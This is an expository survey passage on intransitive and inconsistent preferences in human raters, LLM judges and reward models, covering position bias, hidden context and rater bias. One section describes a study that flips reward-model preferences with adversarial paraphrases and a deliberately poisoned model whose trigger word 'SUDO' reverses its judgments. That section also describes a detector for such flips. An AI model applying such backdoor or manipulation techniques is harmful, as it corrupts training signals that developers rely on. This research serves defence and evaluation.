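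Regenwetter and colleagues' test also assumes that every choice is an independent draw. Birnbaum checked this in their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, rounds close together were more alike than rounds far apart. People's preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment, so the assumption was probably wrong.

Birnbaum prefers to estimate the rate of mistakes directly by asking each question twice in the same round. If a person makes mistakes at a rate e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A person who gives different answers 18% of the time therefore makes a mistake about 10% of the time, and we should expect a few circular choices from that person. In an experiment with 327 people that used this method, the estimated share with truly circular preferences among three gambles was about 1%. So Birnbaum rejects the test but agrees there is very little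 evidence for the kind of circular preferences Tversky described.

Nobody can apply this method to Tversky's experiment, because only the choice shares survive. Developers who collect human feedback can avoid this problem by keeping every vote, along with its time and an anonymous code for the rater, and by repeating some questions.

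## Inconsistent verdicts from language-model judges and reward models

Developers often ask a language model, called an LLM judge, which of two answers is better, because asking people the same questions repeatedly is slow and expensive. Fatigue and memory of the last question don't affect the judge's verdicts, and a developer can often read off the probability it gives to each verdict instead of collecting hundreds of votes. Its verdicts can still be circular, with A rated better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

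### Why a judge can contradict itself

A scalar reward model can't rank answers in a circle, because it scores each one separately. A judge compares two answers at a time, so comparing three takes three separate runs, and nothing forces the third verdict to be consistent with the first two.

Even a sensible rule can produce a circle. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

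| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, this circle refutes the assumption that the judge ranks answers on a single scale of quality. It is evidence about the judge, a learned stand-in for people, whereas a circle in human votes is evidence about people or about an analyst's model of them. The judge may have learned the circle from real human preferences, but showing that would require human votes on the same three pairs.

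### Intransitive triples

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. Each judge compared three language models' answers, two at a time, for each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The study presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities that the judge preferred a given answer. It treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and called three verdicts intransitive if no ranking, even one with ties, matched them all.

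The next table shows the share of intransitive triples under this rule and under a stricter one that treats any average above 50% as a win.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, strict | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
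| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent most often when the three models being judged were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, had a high rate of inconsistency regardless of how close the models were, but only when ties counted.

A count of intransitive triples treats slight and severe inconsistencies alike, so Xu and colleagues also use a graded measure. For each pair in a triple, they compute the preference that Bradley-Terry implies from the other two pairs and measure how far it is from the judge's actual preference. The triple's score is the average of these three differences. In log odds, each difference equals the cycle sum, so a triple scores zero only when its cycle sum is zero. GPT-4-Turbo's average score rose from 0.112 when the models being compared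 were clearly different in quality to 0.143 when they were close, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed at about 0.26.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions had at least one comparison where swapping the answers changed the verdict.

Strong position bias can create intransitive triples even if the judge's underlying ranking is consistent. For example, a judge might score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but add 4 to the log odds of whichever answer comes first. It would pick A over B 99% of the time when A is first and 5% of the time when A is second, which averages 52%. B over C also averages 52%, and A over C averages 56%. Under the tie rule, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, so the triple counts as intransitive. Position bias probably explains much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's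 rate of intransitive triples, which is over 20%, and why that rate falls to 2% or less under the strict rule.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders keeps a constant position bias from producing a strict circle, because the average still rises with the gap in scores. A strict circle must then have another cause, such as a bias that varies from pair to pair or criteria that change from one comparison to the next.

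Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of intransitivity, because some triples were intransitive even though none of their verdicts changed with the order of the answers. The evidence is thin. When the three models were closely matched, GPT-4-Turbo gave stable verdicts on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one of these was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. But this comparison doesn't prove that position bias caused the 67, because closely matched answers make a verdict easier to flip and a consistent ranking harder to find.

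*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Among triples whose verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, at most 1.7% formed a circle, and none did in four of the eight test conditions. But the samples were small. Finding no circles in 117 triples, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

Averaging over many instructions also hides contradictions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no majority cycle among 20 language models. AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed baseline, so its comparisons can't form a cycle. But when the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

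### Other judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, tested judges released in 2024 and 2025 and found circular preferences in 4.7% of GPT-4o's triples, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. Such averages can mislead because contradictions tend to cluster. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), the median document produced no transitivity violations for any judge, while a minority produced severe inconsistency.

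Most published rates are for models that developers have since replaced. Newer models can also be inconsistent. The Apple Watch experiment described earlier rejected every mixture of fixed rankings for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. But that experiment used menus of many sizes, so it doesn't measure how often either model's pairwise verdicts form a circle.

### Written reasoning

Developers often ask a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The models compared answers from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human verdicts. The table gives results for verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers. Accuracy means agreement with human judges on pairs where they were unanimous.

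| Judge | Written reasoning | Intransitive triples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 4.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 2.3% | 76.5% |

Reasoning made both judges more accurate but less consistent. Xu and colleagues saw a similar rise in contradictions with GPT-4-Turbo. When the three models being compared were close in quality, reasoning raised the number of intransitive triples from 68 to 153 out of 805, or from 23 to 47 under the strict rule. Reasoning also made individual verdicts less likely to change with the order of the answers, so a simple increase in position bias can't explain the rise.

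A more likely explanation is that reasoning makes the judge more confident. Wang and colleagues found that verdicts were much closer to 0% or 100% after reasoning. If the order still changes the verdict, the judge now gives A a probability near 100% in one order and near 0% in the other. These average to about 50%, which hides any slight preference and produces a tie or an arbitrary winner.

How the analyst combines verdicts from the two orders affects the intransitivity rate even more than reasoning does. If the analyst takes the likelier verdict in each order and counts any disagreement as a tie, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning is 23.4% instead of 4.0%. An intransitivity rate therefore means little unless the study also explains how it handled order and ties.

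### Homelessness and emergency triage

An inconsistent judge could do more harm when it ranks people instead of answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) tested how three small open models from 2024 and 2025 set priorities for services. In one task, the models read questionnaires from homeless households in St. Louis and decided which of two households was more vulnerable. The households fell into three groups: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. In the other task, they read the records of 500 emergency patients and decided which of two patients should be seen first.

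The researchers measured consistency with a coefficient from 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples / largest possible number)

In a large group, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, so ζ is close to 1 minus four times the circular share. A judge that chooses at random scores about 0. A second measure, stability, compares the rankings from two runs of the procedure, each on a different random sample of 40% of the pairs. A stability of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

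| Group | Llama 3 8B: consistency, stability | DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled): consistency, stability | Qwen2.5 7B: consistency, stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
| Families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

These consistency scores mean that roughly 2–5% of triples were circular. Llama was the most consistent model in every group, and Qwen was the most stable, though the three models were nearly tied on stability for emergency patients. A hospital that checked only consistency could therefore choose a different model from one that checked only stability.

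Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as they added more people, whereas it fell quickly in their Bradley-Terry simulation. Their conclusion that the models' errors don't have the structure Bradley-Terry predicts doesn't follow from this. Their smaller groups were random subsets of the full group, and a random subset has the same share of circular triples on average, whatever causes the errors. The share falls in the simulation because the scores are equally spaced, so each added person widens the range of scores and makes most comparisons easy.

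### A matching test for reward models

A scalar reward model passes every test for circles, so an analyst who wants to find a contradiction has to add an assumption. A natural one is that wording shouldn't change which answer wins if the meaning stays the same. The test has three steps:

1. Take a better and a worse answer that the reward model ranks correctly.
2. Reword both without changing their meaning, so that people would still prefer the same one.
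3. Score the new versions and see whether the order has flipped.

Suppose the better answer scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.9, but after both are reworded they score 0.7 and 1.0. These scores rank the four texts consistently and conflict only with the assumption that rewording doesn't change which answer is preferred.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this test to four reward models. Two are recent Skywork models, one is Beaver-7B, which its developers trained for safety, and one is a model that researchers deliberately poisoned with false training examples. The study changes the text in three ways:

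- **Paraphrase.** The method finds the words that most affect the reward model's scores and asks GPT-4o to reword the answers at those points. It repeats this up to 15 times, until the preference flips.
- **Added phrases.** The better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful, and the worse answer gets a sentence of praise. The method tries up to five such pairs of phrases.
- **Backdoor.** The word "SUDO" appears in the prompt. The poisoned model's training data had linked this word to reversed preferences.

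The next table shows how often the first two methods flipped a correct preference. Anthropic HH contains conversations that test for harmful replies, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite false answers.

| Reward model | HH, paraphrase | HH, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 4B) | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
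| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned model | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The backdoor flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences on HH and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

These are worst-case rates, because the method searched for changes that would cause a flip. Ordinary rewording would presumably flip far fewer preferences. The rates also cover only the pairs that a model initially ranked correctly. On TruthfulQA, that was 28% of pairs for each Skywork model and 14% for Beaver-7B, so the highest rates apply to a small and unusual part of the data.

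A flip may also mean that the added assumption is wrong. A person who reads "this response may be harmful" at the end of an answer might reasonably trust it less. Some paraphrases also change the tone. One reply to a user who feels better when drunk began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its paraphrase began with "Wow". An analyst should therefore check whether human raters still prefer the same answer after the change.

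The study also builds a detector for flipped preferences. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each pair of answers, a small classifier takes the difference in each feature as input. On paraphrased HH pairs, the detector was right 92–95% of the time, compared with 51–56% for a classifier that used the raw internal activity. However, the task was to separate flipped pairs from untouched originals, so the detector may partly be picking up the rewording itself, which would also be present in paraphrases that don't flip the preference.

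### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Comparisons between judges suggest that more consistent judges are also more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was both more accurate and more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B. Pokharel and colleagues found the same relationship in simulations, where more consistent rankings (those with a higher ζ) were closer to the true order. But the simulated judges made only random errors, so fewer contradictions necessarily meant fewer mistakes. Real judges also make systematic errors. A judge that always favours the longer answer never contradicts itself, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

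GPT-3.5-Turbo may be an example. It was the weaker judge, but under the strict rule it had fewer circles than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, decided its verdicts once they had averaged out the effect of order.

A change in prompting can make a judge both more accurate and less consistent. Asking for written reasoning had this effect on both of Wang and colleagues' judges on MT-Bench. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the average scores rules out circles, but GPT-4o was then at most 84.8% accurate, compared with 87.3% when it compared answers directly with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with separate scores, at 81.5% compared with 80.0%. A developer can reasonably distrust a judge that produces many circles, but needs human verdicts to choose between two ways of prompting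 it.

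## Finding the assumption that failed

Repeating questions and collecting more votes can show that a contradiction is real, but not which assumption caused it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906, when he argued that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses at once. Unlike a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel, a physicist is like a doctor who can't dissect the patient and has to infer the fault from its effects on the whole body.

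An analyst can test possible explanations of a contradiction, much as a doctor orders more tests to choose between diagnoses. Each explanation usually predicts something besides the contradiction, which the analyst can check against different data.

### One cycle and six possible causes

Suppose a company shows people pairs of answers to a question about a sore knee and asks which is more helpful. Each pair gets 1,000 votes, all from different people. The votes favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by 55% to 45%. The cycle sum is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.11, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

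| Possible cause | Can it produce this cycle alone? | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have different values | yes | all three pairs judged by the same raters |
| The model omits a context variable | yes | separate fits for each value of the variable |
| Different attributes decide different pairs | yes | repeated answers from one person, or full rankings |
| Order effects | yes, if the order was unbalanced | the same pairs in swapped order |
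| Uneven attention | no | response times, or extra time and help for some raters |
| Wrong link between reward and choice | no | a fit that leaves the link open |

### What a majority cycle rules out

Replacing the curve that Bradley-Terry uses to turn reward differences into probabilities can repair some violations, but not a majority cycle. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that under any steadily rising curve, the higher-scoring of two responses wins more often against any third response. In the example, A must score higher than B because it beats B, yet A beats C in only 45% of comparisons, while B beats C in 55%.

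If the majorities agree on an order but the cycle sum isn't zero, the curve may still be wrong, and the analyst can fit a looser model. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) requires only a form of stochastic transitivity and shows that the preference probabilities can still be estimated at the same rate as under Bradley-Terry. A recent model described by Fang and colleagues keeps the scores but leaves the curve unspecified. If that model fits and Bradley-Terry doesn't, the curve was probably wrong.

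Uneven attention can't produce a majority cycle alone either. In Xing's model, the log odds for a pair are:

log odds = default + attention × (difference in reward)

Reward and attention mean the same as in Xing's earlier example, and attention can't be negative. The default is a tendency that doesn't depend on the reward, such as a habit of choosing the answer on the left. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people examine a question less closely when information about it is harder to get.

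Without defaults, the majority can never favour the response with the lower reward, and uneven attention changes only the size of the majority. A majority cycle would therefore need A's reward to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

### Reward, attention and defaults

Once defaults are allowed, the model can explain any votes. Xing's proof takes one step. Choose any rewards and any attention levels, and set each pair's default to whatever is left over:

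default = observed log odds − attention × (difference in reward)

The next table does this for the knee answers with attention fixed at 1. The two sets of rewards rank the answers in opposite orders, but both reproduce the votes exactly.

| Pair | Observed log odds | Default if rewards are A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 | Default if rewards are A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.80 | 1.20 |
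| B over C | 0.20 | −0.80 | 1.20 |
| C over A | 0.20 | 2.20 | −1.80 |

With more votes, we could measure the log odds more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how to divide them. A larger neural network or a prior belief about rewards doesn't solve this on its own, because the votes fit every division equally well.

An even split is ambiguous for the same reason. Two medical answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few raters notice. Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Xing shows that the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/attention², so halving attention quadruples it.

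Response times add information about how strong a preference is. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much. It carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of that difference, ignoring which bar was closer, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains this pattern with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a stronger preference reaches it sooner.

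A slow answer doesn't show whether the options are nearly equal or differ in a way that is hard to notice, since weak evidence would slow raters down in both cases. A rater who misses an error completely may even answer quickly. A more direct test would be to vary how closely raters can check the options, for instance by giving a random half of them more time and a fact-checking tool. If their votes move away from an even split, the other raters were probably missing something.

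Order effects are a kind of default that is easier to test. If the company always put A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, people who chose the left-hand answer 55% of the time would produce the whole cycle even if the three answers were equally good. Swapping the sides would reverse the cycle. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, a constant tendency to choose one side can't produce a majority cycle, and the same is true of position bias in LLM judges.

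### Consistent people, circular majorities

Raters with different values can produce a cycle even if each has a consistent ranking, as in the earlier two-thirds example. The 55% cycle arises if 65% of people are split equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and the other 35% are split equally among the reverses of those rankings.

Liu and colleagues prove that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all the responses, and that the rankings are drawn independently. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, and the chance of at least one majority cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

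With three raters, for example, the majorities on any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, and the orders within different groups are independent. The chance that none of the ten groups has a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, where some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as responses are added.

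These cycles are less damaging to reward models than they first appear. Under the Luce model, a rater ranks one response above another with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. The wider population therefore has no majority cycle, and the cycles arise because the panel of raters is finite. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three has a cycle 2.5% of the time, while a panel of 101 has one less than 0.1% of the time. The cycles are mostly sampling noise if the panel is a sample of future users, but they are a real obstacle if a developer wants to respect the majorities of that particular panel.

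Real populations don't have to follow the Luce model, and some have cycles. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle. The knee example has three answers and 1,000 votes per pair, so its cycle can't be due to a small panel.

Their condition for a reward model is weaker than the cycle-sum condition. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, a reward model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle, but they require only that the reward be higher for the majority's choice in each pair. The cycle-sum condition requires the reward to reproduce the percentages, which is why an earlier example had no majority cycle and still no Bradley-Terry reward. When 60% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the right order but the wrong percentages. Even when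 rewards with the right order exist, a Bradley-Terry fit may not find them, as Xing's reversed ranking showed.

### Hidden context

Differences between raters are one example of a broader problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the date, the criterion the rater applied or a passing error of judgment. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, averaged over all the hidden contexts.

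This can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it then gives users an average benefit of 1.2 units but gets only 20% of the votes. If the low-income students gained only two units, mentioning it would do harm on average, yet the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

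Response times might supply the missing information, since people with more at stake may answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can identify the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group. The proof assumes that everyone follows a drift-diffusion model with the same threshold, an assumption that a group of careful and hasty raters would violate.

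If the analyst suspects a particular variable, the simplest test is to fit a separate reward for each of its values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to look for hidden context without knowing what it is. Their model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and they calculate:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses)

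A low r² suggests that something outside the data is changing people's judgments. The test used the full Anthropic HH dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The table gives r² for two versions of the model, one with normal distributions and one with a fixed list of possible scores.

| Training data | Normal distributions | Fixed list of scores |
|---|---|---|
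| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without recording which | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the criteria lowered r² in both versions. But an r² of 0.53 occurs both for combined data and for a single criterion, so no fixed cut-off would distinguish the two, and an analyst needs separate fits for comparison. The version with normal distributions also can't represent a majority cycle, because it always predicts that most people prefer the response with the higher average score.

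Separate fits can mislead if they divide the data too finely. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds artificial cycles from three responses, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on a different quality such as honesty or helpfulness. Fitting each quality separately would leave only one pair per fit, and one pair can't form a cycle. The cycle would therefore disappear whether or not those qualities had caused it. To test whether they did, the analyst needs votes on all three pairs for each quality.

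### Answers from the same person

In the knee example, A might be the most detailed answer, B the kindest and C the most practical. If raters have different values, each rater's three choices will form a ranking, apart from mistakes. But a single rater might judge A against B on detail, B against C on kindness and C against A on practicality, and the cycle would then appear within individual raters' choices.

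*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) formalises the second possibility. In its model, people compare each pair only on the features that stand out for that pair, but would use every feature if they ranked all the items at once. This suggests asking new raters to rank all three answers together. The majorities calculated from these rankings should still form a cycle if the original cycle came from different values, but not if it came from shifting attributes.

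*Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes a sharper design, with 98 economics students in its main test. The options differed in the risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days with migraine. The researchers set the values so that anyone who picked the option that was better on most attributes, as the LLM judge did in the earlier example, would choose in a circle. This rule predicts the circle's direction, whereas careless mistakes can produce circles in either direction.

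One set of answers per person isn't enough, because people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". But people can change their answers without having circular preferences. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people made each of ten choices 15 times for art, brands and gambles. Most participants' choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preference, including those of everyone with ventromedial frontal damage.

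Repeating a question can also reveal that a rater has no preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Rewording a prompt tests whether ratings stay the same when only the wording changes. When the same person rated the harmfulness of two prompts that meant the same thing but used different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of pairs.

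Neither test can detect when raters understand the question differently, because each rater can still be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. To find such differences, the analyst has to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

### Wrong options and wrong biases

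An analyst who infers rewards from behaviour can also vary one assumption at a time, such as which options the person had. Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid that contained lava, with a robot that was wrong about which paths they had considered. In the worst of five classes of mismatch, the best path was one that only the robot considered, and the person had also considered paths that the robot left out. The robot then lost an average of 2.06 units of reward compared with one that knew the person's real options. The average loss in each of the other four classes was 0.23 or less. The median loss was zero in every class, so a few extreme cases account for the difference.

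In one such case, the person considers two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad path but thinks several shorter, safer ones were available. Since the chosen path is the worst of the options the robot considers, it concludes that the person likes lava and long paths. Nothing in the data contradicts this. Showing the person one of the safer paths and seeing whether they switch would reveal the error, just as a shop assistant could point out the cheaper peanuts in the earlier example.

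The person may instead know all the options but choose among them in a biased way. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated such biases by altering the Bellman update, which sets the value of a situation to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Changing one part of the update at a time produced simulated people who choose noisily, overestimate their control, expect good luck, weigh losses more heavily than gains or plan only a few steps ahead.

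When the robot assumed noisy rationality but the person had a different bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped. Identifying the type of bias may therefore be useful even without its exact strength, though real people probably have several biases at once.

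Different biases can explain the same behaviour, so the analyst has to choose situations where those biases predict different behaviour. Suppose a person takes a small reward nearby and ignores a larger one far away. They may be short-sighted, or they may value the two almost equally. If both rewards are close by, a short-sighted person will nearly always take the larger one, while someone who values them almost equally will often take the smaller.

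### A worked diagnosis

The following results are invented to illustrate how the company could investigate its 55% cycle.

1. **Existing votes.** The sampling error is too small to explain the cycle, and a majority cycle rules out a wrong link or uneven attention as the only cause.
2. **Order.** The company finds that it showed every pair equally often in both orders. Each answer gets about six points more when it comes first, for all three pairs. This is a real order effect, but it is constant and balanced, so it can't have caused the cycle.
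3. **Individuals.** The company asks 600 new raters to judge all three pairs twice, with unrelated questions in between. The cycle appears again. Raters change their answer to the same question 9.5% of the time, which implies a mistake rate of 5%. If everyone has a consistent ranking, mistakes should make about 5% of raters look circular. If the cycle comes from people with circular preferences, and everyone else is evenly divided among the six rankings, the figure should be about 14%. The company finds 31 circular raters in the first round, or 5.2%, so shifting attributes are an unlikely cause.
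4. **Context.** The company asks the same raters what they took "helpful" to mean. They divide evenly into three groups, and none has a majority cycle:

| Meaning of "helpful" | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | Prefer C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| Supportive | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| Practical | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| All raters | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Each group judged all three pairs, so its votes could have contradicted Bradley-Terry, but each group's cycle sum is 0.02, well within sampling error. Raters may still have invented these meanings afterwards to justify their choices, so the company gives each of another 600 raters one of the three definitions, chosen at random. The same three rankings appear. The most likely cause is that the original question left "helpful" undefined. Some raters may have chosen a definition because of what they value, so the company would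 still need interviews to find out how much of the disagreement a clearer question would remove.

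## Wrong models that produce no contradiction

The company in the knee example looked for a fault in its question only because the votes formed a cycle. If all its raters had shared one bias, the votes could have passed every test described so far and still put the answers in the wrong order. A wrong model can also go undetected because it merges responses that people tell apart, because it is flexible enough to fit any data, or because its error is too small to show in the fit.

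### A bias with the form of a reward

Suppose raters compare three answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A covers every risk at length, B leaves some out, and C is a single line. On reflection, the raters would give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. But the raters also like short answers, which adds 1.5 to B's appeal and 3 to C's.

| Pair | Log odds on reflection | Share on reflection | Log odds with the bias | Share with the bias |
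|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | −0.5 | 38% |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | −0.5 | 38% |
| A over C | 2 | 88% | −1 | 27% |

The bias reverses the whole ranking. The cycle sum is −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0, and rewards of 2, 2.5 and 3 reproduce the votes exactly. Collecting more votes would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

Xing proves that this happens whenever attention is the same for every pair and each pair's default is the difference between two numbers, one for each response. The fitted reward is then:

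fitted reward = attention × reward on reflection + bias

The ranking of a pair reverses if the difference in bias is larger than attention times the difference in reward. Hurried raters are therefore easier to mislead. With attention at 1, B needs a bonus of more than 1 to overtake A, but with attention at 0.5, any bonus above 0.5 is enough.

A less regular bias would be easier to detect. Suppose the raters favour the shorter answer only when it is much shorter. The bonus of 3 then affects only the choice between A and C. The raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with log odds of 1, so the votes form a majority cycle.

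*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and that real raters reward sycophancy, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. But some of the preference for length seems justified. Two methods of removing it from reward models made them less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer answer.

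Even a small bias can matter. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raters' working conditions shift a preference from 50% to 53%. This shift adds 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. A language model trained against that reward may then show the bias more strongly than the raters did.

*BA-DPO* (2026) models rater bias as an extra term attached to an attribute the developer names, such as length, so that the developer can remove it. The developer still has to decide whether the preference is a bias, because the votes on the medical answers would be the same if the raters had a good reason to want short ones.

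### Cycles that disappear when responses merge

An embedding is the numerical description of a response that a reward model scores. As in the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, a coarse embedding can merge responses and hide a cycle. Dong and colleagues show how this affects a reward model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its training loss exceeds the lowest loss possible:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

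Both parts are calculated from merged preferences. The merged preference for a pair of responses is the average of people's real preferences over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from it. The embedding loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real preferences and the merged ones, and the agreement cost is the average divergence between the merged preferences and the reward model's predictions. The parts add up exactly because each merged preference is an average of the real ones it replaces.

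For example, suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the embedding gives A and C the same representation, the merged response beats B 60% of the time, the average of 80% for A and 40% for C. The next table gives the losses in nats for the best reward when people compare all three pairs equally often.

| What the embedding can distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
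|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Only B from the other two | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Nothing | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 |

In the middle row, the reward reproduces the merged preferences perfectly, so an analyst who tests the merged data will find no cycle. But the reward ranks C above B, even though 60% of people prefer B.

If the comparison graph has no loops, analysts may have to merge responses themselves, for example by length, style or the language model that wrote them. This creates loops to test, but averaging within groups may hide cycles among the individual responses.

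In the earlier results on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, one of these losses, the embedding loss, fell with more dimensions, while the other, the agreement cost, rose. Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

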